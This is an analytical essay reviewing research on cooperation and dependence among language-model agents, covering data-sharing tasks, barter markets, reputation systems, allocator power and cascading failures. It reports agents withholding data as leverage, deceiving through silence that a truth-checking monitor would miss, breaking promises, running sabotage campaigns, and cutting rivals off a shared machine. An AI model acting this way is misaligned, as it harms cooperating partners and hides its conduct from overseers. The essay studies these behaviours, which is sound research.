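Hidden-profile agents may keep quiet about a fact because they don't realise that it matters. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ruled out this explanation. Ten agents each started with their own share of 100 pieces of information, and a public directory listed who had what. To complete a task, an agent needed a particular set of four pieces, most of which others usually held. Agents could send unlimited requests and replies, and they kept a copy of any piece they sent.

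This is close to mutual dependence in data, since each agent's tasks required pieces that others held. But the researchers instructed all the agents to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. Sending a piece did not change the sender's own revenue, so there was no social dilemma.

A simple program that always requested missing pieces, answered requests and submitted tasks completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why language models did worse, Yadav and colleagues ran two further versions of the experiment. In one, software requested every missing piece, so the agents only had to send pieces and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request, so no agent could withhold anything. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

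| Model | Normal version | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understood the task but failed to share. The evidence is strongest for o3, whose agents wrote private notes before acting. Of these notes, 39% contained explicit plans to withhold data or bargain with it, and one described a piece of data as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

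The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests in the normal version, and automating the requests should have made its work easier, but it completed only a third as many tasks. It may have had trouble handling so many requests at once, which would be more a lack of skill than an unwillingness to cooperate.

The o3 agents could see that others needed their data, and they treated this need as leverage, or what Emerson would call power over the agents that depended on them. This could make sense for a data agent with its own client, because once it gives data away, it can't trade that data for anything. But these agents had a common goal, and ten agents that each wait for something in return can delay everyone's work. Awareness of mutual dependence seems to have made cooperation worse in this case.

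o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the simple program's total, when senders received a $1,000 bonus for each piece of data they shared, a small sum next to the $10,000 for completing a task. The bonus gave senders a reason of their own to share, which the other agents' need had not done. Explicitly telling agents to send data when asked raised o3's output by 83%.

### Lies and silence

An agent can also mislead others by leaving something out. In the 2026 study *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues observed GPT-5.4 agents as they gathered resources and messaged each other in ordinary language. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Each group had aligned, competing or mixed goals. The researchers did not vary how much the agents needed each other's information, so the study is evidence about withholding under different goals more than about dependence.

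Aligned agents deceived most often. About 29% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 22% for competitive agents and 19% in the mixed groups. But these percentages cover only the messages the agents sent. Competitive agents withdrew from communication and hoarded resources, so they had fewer occasions to lie. The gap between aligned and competitive agents was much larger when measured by how often they had an opportunity to deceive.

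The aligned agents' deception was also mostly unplanned. Their private plans had indicated it in about 19% of the rounds with some form of deception, compared with 80% for competitive agents. Some unplanned false messages may have been careless, though they would mislead a partner just as badly. False claims became two to seven times as common from the early to the late rounds, as the agents' settlement ran down its resources.

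When agents planned to deceive, they mostly kept quiet. Depending on the goals, 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message. A monitor that checks only whether messages are true would have missed these cases. For an energy agent that relies on a data agent, silence about a faulty wind sensor can be as harmful as an invented reading.

Shi's earlier ten-round games required agents to announce their actions publicly, so agents that planned to deceive could not stay silent and had to announce one action and then take another. Agents also broke their promises much more often in some games than in others. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its commitments in a game about splitting a restaurant bill but only 15% in one where the group's result depended on its weakest contributor. Honesty in one kind of exchange may therefore be a poor predictor of honesty in another.

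### Finding the liar

Anthropic also tested whether agents can cope with a dishonest source. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, each covering part of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The listener had no warning that any source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

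The listeners made worse decisions as the dishonest scout lied more often. Mythos 5's accuracy held up best, staying near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the listeners with a policy of believing everyone and a policy of ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the better of the two.

The listener needed data from the scouts, but the scouts followed a script and needed nothing from the listener. The experiment therefore tested only whether an agent that needs data can judge its sources, and many agents could not do so reliably. It could not test whether the scouts would have been more honest if they had also depended on the listener.

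More suspicion would not fix this by itself. In the hidden-profile test, the agent with the decisive fact is often alone in disagreeing with the group, as the liar is among the scouts. An agent that dismisses every lone report would ignore the liar but also the colleague who knows about the dam. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions such as courts, peer review and reputation to decide when to trust a lone dissenter, and that AI agents don't yet have equivalents.

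When sources overlap, an agent can check them against each other, and it also depends less on each one. The listener could catch the liar only because other scouts covered some of the same ground. An energy agent with three suppliers of wind readings can compare them and drop the one that doesn't fit, but each supplier also has less power over it. If only one data agent has the readings, the energy agent depends on it completely and has no other readings to check against.

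## Does needing to trade stop agents from cheating?

The most direct evidence comes from Ng and Shen's marketplace, where agents gain nothing unless they trade. They can also cheat when they trade, which DeepMind's fruit-farming agents cannot do.

### How the marketplace works

Eighteen language-model agents barter three goods, A, B and C. Each agent can make only one good, and six agents make each. An agent loses 1 point of utility (its score) for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of either of the other two goods. Its own good is worth nothing to it. The energy agent and the data agent faced the same values in the model of repeated exchange.

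All the agents ran on the model DeepSeek-V3. The prompt told each agent that it had no obligation to cooperate and that its only goal was to maximise its own total utility. Each agent could trade only with its seven to nine neighbours, and at least three of them made each good it needed. Each agent therefore depended completely on the other specialists as a group, but not on any one of them.

Each round begins with spoilage, which removes 20% of what an agent has left from the previous round. The software rounds the remainder down, so an agent with one unit left loses it. Agents then decide how much to produce, send private messages to neighbours or public messages to everyone, trade, and finally consume the goods they need.

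Suppose Agent 1 has made a unit of A and offers it to Agent 7 for a unit of B. Agent 7's prompt includes a lifetime count of its trades and defections with Agent 1, and details of their last five rounds. Agent 7 can accept, reject or defect. If it accepts, each agent gives up 1 and gains 3. If it defects, it takes the unit of A and keeps its B, so Agent 1 loses 1 and gets nothing in return. An agent that makes two units and trades them for the two goods it needs ends the round with 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

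The temptation to defect is fairly small. Agent 7 gets nothing from consuming its own unit of B, and a single unit spoils before the next round. Defecting therefore helps it only if it can quickly swap that unit with someone else, or if it saved 1 by never making the unit.

### Eight versions of the market

Ng and Shen ran eight versions of this market for 200 rounds each. In one, agents had only their messages and memories to protect them. Each of the others added a safeguard. They also introduced programs that always defect: four after round 50, four after round 100 and eight after round 150. By the end, these programs made up 16 of the 34 agents, or 47%.

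The table shows the utility that the average ordinary agent accumulated.

| Version | What it adds | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program can carry out a trade for both sides | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see public reputation scores and can change neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator fines or suspends agents for bad conduct | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
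| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign deals with a penalty of 6 for breaking them | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's record | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Courts | A victim can pay 1 to file a complaint against a defector | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 away from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

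Mediation raised utility by 29% compared with communication alone. But four of the seven safeguards left agents worse off than having none.

### Why mediation helped and contracts did not

Before the first round, agents proposed rules for the mediator and voted on them. After that, both sides of a trade could hand it to the mediator, which swapped the goods so that neither could defect. This took a single action and had no fee.

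Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and no agent defected in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that having a mediator available deterred cheating even when agents did not use it. Agents may instead have traded directly only with partners they already trusted. Their prompt included advice to use the mediator with any partner that had a history of defection.

Mediation can explain why the defectors did little harm, but not why ordinary agents earned more after the defectors arrived. The ordinary agents may have become better at trading over time. A 200-round run without defectors would have helped settle this.

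Contracts cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. An ordinary trade needed only an offer and a reply, whereas a contract required drafting, review, signing and delivery. Agents drafted 4,817 contracts. Their partners rejected 723 and let 725 expire, and 708 of the 3,330 that came due were breached. Ng and Shen attribute the drop in trades to the extra steps, agents' fear of the penalty, and the loss of trust after breaches. They add that honest agents did not need enforcement and so gained nothing from it.

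The 2,156 failed contracts equal only about a fifth of the 9,846 missing trades, so most of the fall must have come from deals that agents never proposed. The extra steps are a likely reason, though wariness may also have contributed.

The number of trades is a poor measure of how well a market works. With contracts, agents made 78% fewer trades but had only 7% less utility, so each trade must have been worth much more. With mediation, they made a third fewer trades than with communication alone but gained more from them.

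### Why punishment made things worse

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to free-riding, because each agent would rather leave the burden of punishing to others. But if agents had rarely punished anyone, the market with sanctions should have done about as well as the one without. Instead, it was far behind in the first 50 rounds (189 against 318), before any permanent defectors had arrived.

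Ordinary agents may have been punishing one another. Each unit spent on a sanction takes 1 unit of utility from the punisher and 3 from the target.

Ng and Shen's explanation for the courts has the same weakness. They say that the filing fee and the fines for false complaints discouraged agents from using the courts, but unused courts should not have reduced utility in the first 50 rounds from 318 to 206.

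Public reputation had a flaw in its formula:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest result

Each agent's score is updated with its latest result, which is 1 for a successful trade and 0 for a defection. Every agent starts with a perfect score of 1, including a newcomer that intends to cheat. After six defections in a row, its score is still 0.53, and it drops below 0.5 only after the seventh. Agents could also see the raw trade counts, but from the score alone they would have been slow to spot a cheater.

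### An attack on the mediated market

Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market. They replaced the simple defectors with saboteurs run by the same language model and tested six versions of the saboteurs' instructions, learning from each failure.

The strongest version of the sabotage combined bad-faith offers with messages that set honest partners against each other. It worked partly because agents could check claims about past trades but not claims about another agent's intentions. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Over the whole run, honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350, but the market did not collapse and honest agents still gained from taking part. The saboteurs attacked only the mediated market, so it is unclear how much worse the other markets would have done.

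Chance may also have influenced these results, because the researchers ran each version only once. The first set of saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%, about as much as the strongest set lowered it. Ng and Shen think the first saboteurs acted as extra trading partners. If chance alone can produce a change of that size, only mediation, courts and sanctions clearly differ from communication alone, because the results for the other four safeguards are all within 12% of it.

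### Why the market survived without safeguards

The communication-only market is the most relevant to dependence, because no formal rule there stopped agents from cheating or punished them for it. The average ordinary agent in this market still gained about 6 in utility per round. Its utility was only 11% lower in the last 50 rounds, when nearly half the population always defected, than in the first 50. These results contrast with Ng and Shen's starting view that unconstrained self-interested agents drift towards defection and lose their gains from trade.

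The ordinary agents may have cheated one another. When one cheats another in a one-for-one swap, the pair's combined utility still rises by 2, compared with 4 for an honest swap. Average utility can therefore stay positive even if ordinary agents often cheat, as long as they keep making offers.

*CoopEval* seems to contradict the result. It tested six models on four social dilemmas, and the recent models nearly always defected in single-round games. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most games.

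Repetition explains most of the contradiction. *CoopEval* counts repetition as one of its safeguards, and agents in the communication-only market already had it, since they dealt with the same neighbours for up to 200 rounds. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates. Models averaged 1.10 in a single round and 1.77 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. In a single round, mediation raised the average to 1.83 and contracts raised it to 1.84.

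Contracts did best across all four games, recovering 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 70% for mediation and 59% for repetition. They may have done better than in the marketplace because players voted on one contract for one decision, whereas traders needed a new contract for every deal. The traders also already dealt with each other repeatedly, so contracts had less to add.

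Repeated interaction also seems to need memory to sustain cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. Agents that could see no past rounds mostly defected, even though they knew the game would probably continue. Where memory made a difference, cooperation was usually highest when agents could see five past rounds or fewer.

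Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. One OpenAI model cooperated in 92% of its choices in the prisoner's dilemma when shown two past rounds, but in only 21% when shown 80. Cooperation recovered substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length. Much of the drop was therefore due to the record of past defections rather than the amount of text.

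The marketplace agents saw the five most recent rounds in detail and a summary of everything earlier. This amount of memory may have been favourable, but Ng and Shen did not try other amounts.

Larger gains from trade might also have helped. With the marketplace's values, the model of repeated exchange gives a threshold of 1/3. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so the threshold is 1/2. The chance of another round was 0.8, well above both thresholds, so the difference should not have mattered much to agents that calculated carefully.

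The effect of dependence remains unknown because agents were equally specialised in all eight versions. A useful comparison would let every agent make the other goods at a cost of 2. Trading would still be better than supplying themselves, but agents would need it less. If they then cheated more, their reduced dependence would be the likely explanation. The test would need several runs and more than one model.

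### Reputation and the choice of partners

Repetition works less well when partners keep changing. In another version of *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, players met a random partner each round and could see that partner's record. Their average payoff was 1.41, compared with 1.77 for players who kept the same partner. When players with random partners could also see the records of those partners' earlier partners, the average was 1.36.

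Reputation worked much better in RepuNet, a system that Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. After each meeting, an agent writes an opinion of its partner, scores the partner between −1 and 1, and decides whether to stay connected. Agents can also pass on gossip.

The researchers tested 20 agents using a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game. Prompts described half the agents as selfish and half as altruistic. In the investment game, an investor's money doubles in the hands of a trustee, who may then break an agreement about how to divide it. The table gives final cooperation rates, averaged over five runs.

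| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents' own assessments of their partners mattered far more than gossip. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive, so it was of limited use for warning about cheats. Two other models produced similar results in the prisoner's dilemma.

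The investment game comes closest to mutual dependence. The investor can only double its money through a trustee, and the trustee has nothing to divide without an investor. But agents got their roles at random, so none was permanently an investor or a trustee.

It is harder to explain why reputation helped so much here but a public score did not help in the marketplace. One difference is that RepuNet's agents could cut off partners they distrusted, which led to clusters of cooperative agents. Marketplace agents had a similar power in the version with network rewiring, which came second. Cooperation was also very low without RepuNet, so it had much more room to improve than in the marketplace, which already worked.

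The prompts may also have contributed. Ren and colleagues had each agent keep an assessment of its own reputation, partly to help it maintain good behaviour. This reminder could encourage cooperation even if no other agent acted on the scores.

### Paying for work that is hard to judge

The marketplace goods are as easy to check as energy, but work such as data analysis can be as hard to judge as data. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market where agents buy and sell such work on behalf of users.

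The market had 25 agents, drawn equally from five models, with skills in five fields. Each agent received tasks from its user but had to hire another agent to do them. Bidders named a price and described their approach. The buyer had to pay at least half of the winning bid, and after inspecting the work decided how much of the other half to pay. In a one-off deal, a purely selfish buyer would never pay more than half.

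Agents completed 1,957 deals over three runs. Buyers paid less than 95% of the agreed price in about 42% of them, mostly because the work was poor. On average, they paid 59% of the bid for work that failed completely and 98% for work that passed every check. They underpaid for only 14% of the work that was at least adequate, even though the rules allowed them to keep up to half the money.

Buyers had a reason to pay, since other agents could look up their payment records before bidding. Some of the underpayment may have been error, because buyers could not see the official quality score and were poor at judging work of middling quality. The rate of underpayment for adequate work ranged from 2% for buyers run by GPT to 16.7% for those run by GLM.

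The records could be misleading. In the version that produced these figures, each payment appeared on both agents' records, so an underpaid seller looked as unreliable as the buyer that underpaid it. A version from July 2026 records payments made and payments received separately.

Liu and colleagues compared this market with one in which agents did their own tasks. Traders ended with $166 on average and self-sufficient agents with $50.50. Part of this gap may come from the accounting, since a buyer's calculated profit includes the full reward for a task whatever the quality of the work, while a self-sufficient agent's reward is smaller when its score is lower. The comparison varies dependence, but because self-sufficient agents have nobody to cheat, it can measure only the value of trade, not how dependence affects honesty.

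Agents instructed to be honest reduced payments more often, apparently because honest assessments of poor work lead to more disputes. Showing agents which model their partners ran on had a larger effect, lowering the share of trades between agents running on different models from 86% to 67%. Agents that avoid other models have fewer alternatives, so they depend more on their remaining partners.

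## What goes wrong when agents rely on one another?

The traders in Ng and Shen's marketplace could always turn to another neighbour, but when a single agent decides who may work at all, the others have no alternative.

### Control over who gets to work

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) studied what agents do with this kind of control. Each world in the study has six identical agents, which run on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model for up to 25 days. An agent starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and shuts down at zero. New energy comes only from solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checks each answer before awarding the energy. Agents can send messages, give energy away and elect a leader, but nobody told them to share, keep promises or form alliances.

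In six worlds, the elected agent was an "allocator" that decided who got each day's puzzles. In six others, the winner was a figurehead, and software handed out the puzzles at random. The elections were the same, so any difference between the two groups should come from the winner's power to allocate puzzles.

Allocators made the worlds less equal. Zhang and Shang averaged two Gini coefficients, one for puzzles assigned and one for energy held. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. The average was 0.085 higher with an allocator (p = 0.025), and the increase was larger for GPT (0.122) than for DeepSeek (0.047). The p-value only just met the threshold they had set in advance, and the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only twelve worlds.

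The Gini coefficient for energy rose by 0.149, but the coefficient for assigned puzzles rose by only 0.020, even though allocators assigned themselves more work than figureheads got by chance. Agents in the twelve worlds solved only 62 puzzles for 944 units of energy, or about 15 units per puzzle, so at least 54 of these puzzles must have been the easiest kind. Inequality may have risen more in energy because an allocator could give everyone a similar number of puzzles and still keep the ones that agents were able to solve.

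The other agents had some power over the allocator because it needed their votes. One candidate wrote to another agent, "Back me for leader", and offered it one of the three puzzles. The candidate won, gave the work to three other agents, and later admitted breaking its promise. The table includes four more worlds where running out of energy had no consequences.

| | Allocator (6 worlds) | Figurehead (6 worlds) | Allocator, energy without consequences (4 worlds) |
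|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and other transfers of energy | 52 | 34 | 1 |
| Loans repaid within a day | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Promises of work | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Promises kept | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Votes exchanged for work | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Longest time an agent went without work (average, days) | 4.17 | 5.67 | 7.75 |

Candidates for figurehead did not promise anyone work, presumably because they would have had none to give. Candidates for allocator broke only one promise by the researchers' strict definition, which counted a promise as broken only if the candidate won and then gave the promised puzzle to someone else. Most of the other unkept promises may have come from candidates that lost.

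Real authority also had benefits. Worlds with an allocator had 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. An agent close to running out of energy might therefore prefer a biased allocator to a random one.

Agents may also take control by force. Anthropic told three agents, none of which knew about the others, to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by cutting off the others' access to the machine. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. These agents shared a machine but needed nothing from each other, so none lost a useful partner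 by locking the others out.

Control over supply could also reinforce itself. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call it "substrate capture" when some agents gain enough influence over shared infrastructure to entrench their own advantage. For example, an energy agent that charges high prices can buy more processors, which leaves its customers with fewer alternatives. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed this at scale. Zhang and Shang's worlds contain a hint of it, since the most frequent officeholder held office 55% of the time in allocator worlds and 45% in figurehead worlds.

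### Real and nominal dependence

Zhang and Shang's remaining worlds help distinguish real dependence from nominal dependence. One had elections, messages and daily energy charges but no productive work. Its agents sent 83 messages but never gave each other energy. They all shut down with energy left because they reached a separate limit on model calls. None of them needed energy from another, so this single world is weak evidence that agents must have productive work before they will trade.

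The four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences are a better test. Agents could still see their energy balances and send each other energy, but an agent with a balance of zero carried on as before. Agents made 1 transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in the four matching worlds where energy mattered. Nearly all of this difference came from two GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents made hardly any transfers even when energy mattered.

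Changing the prompt's wording had much less effect. When Zhang and Shang deleted the instruction to survive but still let agents run out of energy, the agents rescued each other about as often as before. A supply therefore seems to create real dependence when it limits what an agent can do next, whether or not the prompt mentions survival.

Dependence can cause rivalry even when it is only nominal. The agents whose energy had no consequences held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of work, although the work no longer earned them anything they could use. They had more time for politics because they all lasted 25 days, compared with an average of 11 in the twelve main worlds. The increase in promises also came entirely from DeepSeek. Even so, the agents may have treated solving puzzles as their job whether or not it earned them anything useful. A designer who gives agents an energy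 balance that never limits them may get competition for access but no mutual support.

### Working together or keeping apart

Relying on others causes difficulties even when all agents want the same thing, because they have to fit their work together. In another of Anthropic's experiments, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. All the agents in a swarm ran on the same model and shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a "pull request", a proposed edit that took effect only once someone merged it into the main version.

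The agents depended on one another's code but had no separate interests, so the experiment tests their ability to coordinate more than their motives. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests the agents merged and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents.

Swarms running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. With 80 agents each, these swarms opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. Swarms running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 swarm both shared code and merged most of its changes.

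Larger swarms generally merged a smaller fraction of their work. The number of pairs of agents that might interfere with each other rises from 45 in a swarm of 10 to 3,160 in a swarm of 80. Anthropic tried assigning agents to teams and appointing one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference.

Working separately may be sensible if agents lose more time to conflicts than they save by using each other's code. But agents that hardly relied on one another can then still have a smooth record of merged work. Every model produced a poor game, so the experiment cannot show whether Sonnet 5's closer collaboration was worth the effort.

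Coordination was easier when agents did not have to build on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. A swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents searching independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the areas the independent agents had been told to search. Within those areas, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The swarm's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but an agent that missed a flaw did not hold up the others.

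### How a failure travels in a loop

When agents need each other's output, a fault in one can spread to the other and then back to the first. Suppose the energy agent's cooling fails one evening and its processors stop. The data agent can no longer process its wind readings, so it delivers no forecast. By midnight the energy agent has repaired its cooling, but without a forecast it cannot predict when wind power will be cheap. It buys too little electricity and can run only some of its processors the next day. The data agent then gets too little processor time, and its next forecast is worse.

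The size of the total loss depends on how strongly each agent's shortfall affects the other. Suppose the first fault removes a share s of the energy supply. A fraction a of any energy shortfall carries over to data, and a fraction b of any data shortfall carries back to energy. The total loss of energy is then:

s + s(ab) + s(ab)² + … = s/(1 − ab)

If s is 20%, the total loss is about 27% when both fractions are 0.5 and 56% when both are 0.8. When both are 0.9, the formula gives more than 100%, so everything stops. If the energy agent does not need forecasts, b is 0 and the loss stays at 20%. The energy agent's need for forecasts therefore gives it a motive to keep its partner supplied, but also causes its own failures to lead to further losses.

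If both agents stop completely, each may need the other's energy or data to restart. Either could break the deadlock with a small reserve, such as a battery or a recent forecast.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, calculated how failures spread between networks. In their main example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. Each station depends on one computer, and each computer on one station. Each must also stay connected to the main part of its own network. If members have an average of four random links within their own network, a network on its own falls apart only after losing 75% of its members. By their formula, two interdependent networks collapse after one of them loses about 39%. The collapse is sudden, with about 31% of members still working just before it and almost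 none afterwards.

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) links this kind of coupling to the blackout that hit all of Italy in September 2003. But *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) argues that real power grids differ in important ways from such simple models, and that more coupling can sometimes make them safer. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) gives one reason. If losing a control computer never stops a power station, adding the computer can only make the grid more robust. Similarly, an energy agent that can fall back on a fixed schedule can benefit from forecasts without depending on them.

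More specialists can also make a system more fragile. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) emphasises the risk to products that need several inputs, each from a particular supplier. If a forecast needs ten inputs and each arrives 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten arrive about 60% of the time.

False data can spread too, and it is harder to notice than a missed delivery. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, an experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

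It also matters where an error occurs. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected few of the mistakes they received. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models how each agent in a chain changes the errors it receives. In this model, the damage depends on where an error enters, how the agents are connected, and which agent's output the system uses.

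### Identical agents failing together

Agents can also fail at the same time because they make the same choice, even if they pass nothing to each other. When Anthropic simultaneously started 30 agents running the same model, 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

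This was a common pool, but specialists could overload a supplier in a similar way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents repeatedly chose between two roads. A trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly, and longer on the busier road if they did not. When a daily message named the previous day's less crowded road, trips averaged 64 minutes.

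The researchers then added a sentence warning that many other drivers might switch to the recommended road. About 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, which raised the average travel time to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but the crowding lasted for 100 rounds. Groups of people given the same message stayed split almost evenly between the two roads. Claude and Gemini agents also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they did not get stuck on one road.

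A public forecast could lead data agents to overload one energy supplier while another stood idle. Giving agents different information may help. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 95 minutes when Ezaki and colleagues warned everyone, but 65 minutes when they warned five agents and gave the rest only the previous day's travel times.

Acting alike is useful when the shared information is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports on a simulated market in which language-model traders replaced traders that bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as the share of language-model traders grew. When all traders saw commentary claiming that the stated value was too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told them to trade on a lower value,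 so the traders may partly have been following instructions. The result still illustrates the risk of many energy agents relying on one data agent, whose mistakes would mislead them all at once.

The tendency to make the same mistakes also makes backups less useful. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculated how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

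effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. For ten agents running the same small model, ρ was about 0.70, so the group was equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models lowered ρ to 0.40 and raised the effective number of forecasters to 2.2.

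Errors this correlated make a backup less useful. If a data agent and its backup each give a bad forecast 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both fail at once only 1% of the time. That rises to 4.6% with a correlation of 0.40 and 7.3% with a correlation of 0.70, at which point the backup prevents only about a quarter of the failures. These correlations come from quiz questions, and those for wind forecasts could be quite different.

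Buying from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also make similar mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, but found no clear effect of sharing a provider. They compared only seven models, so they could easily have missed such an effect.

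Variety among agents may do harm when a resource is scarce. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven very small models competed for a resource that could serve only some of them. When it could serve fewer than half, a mixed population overloaded it more often than a population of identical agents. But the "identical" agents were independent coin flips, with their odds set to match the resource's capacity. Real agents running the same model would be less independent and would not know the capacity, so this is weak evidence against using different models.

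### What backups do to cooperation

Backup sources can protect agents from both failure and exploitation. *Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (Gehrig and Stenbacka, 2023) treats a second source as insurance against a monopoly supplier that might later abuse its position. Zhang and Shang's allocators would have had less power over the other agents if those agents could have found puzzles elsewhere.

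Protection is rarely complete. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) models a producer that can pay a fee each period to keep a spare supplier ready, but this does not remove the risk of disruption. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, found that networks fail gradually instead of suddenly if enough of their members can run independently. In one case, where every member of one network depended on the other, about 79% of the other network's members had to be able to run on their own for failure to be gradual.

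Backups also change the incentive to cooperate. *Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships* describes agreements that no court can enforce and that depend on the threat to end the relationship. A backup, like a choice of partners, makes the data agent's threat to leave more believable but leaves it with less to lose by cheating.

A reserve that runs out does less damage to this incentive than a permanent alternative. In the earlier model of repeated exchange, honest trade is worth 2 per round to the data agent, and cheating is worth 3 once. Suppose that after it cheats, a reserve gives it 1 per round for m rounds and then runs out. It does at least as well by staying honest if:

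2δ + δᵐ⁺¹ ≥ 1

| Data agent's backup | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Reserve for one round | 0.41 |
| Reserve for two rounds | 0.45 |
| Permanent supplier worth 1 per round | 0.50 |
| Permanent supplier as good as its partner | 1.00 |

*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulations of evolving strategies. Being free to leave helped cooperation, but a high profit from leaving reduced it.

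A reserve can also support cooperation by keeping agents running. If a data agent has a 70% chance of an outage that shuts it down permanently before the next round, its δ is at most 0.3 and it does best to cheat. If a two-round reserve cuts that chance to 20%, δ can be as high as 0.8, above the new threshold of 0.45. Backups are therefore most likely to help cooperation where failures are common and the alternative is clearly worse than the usual partner.

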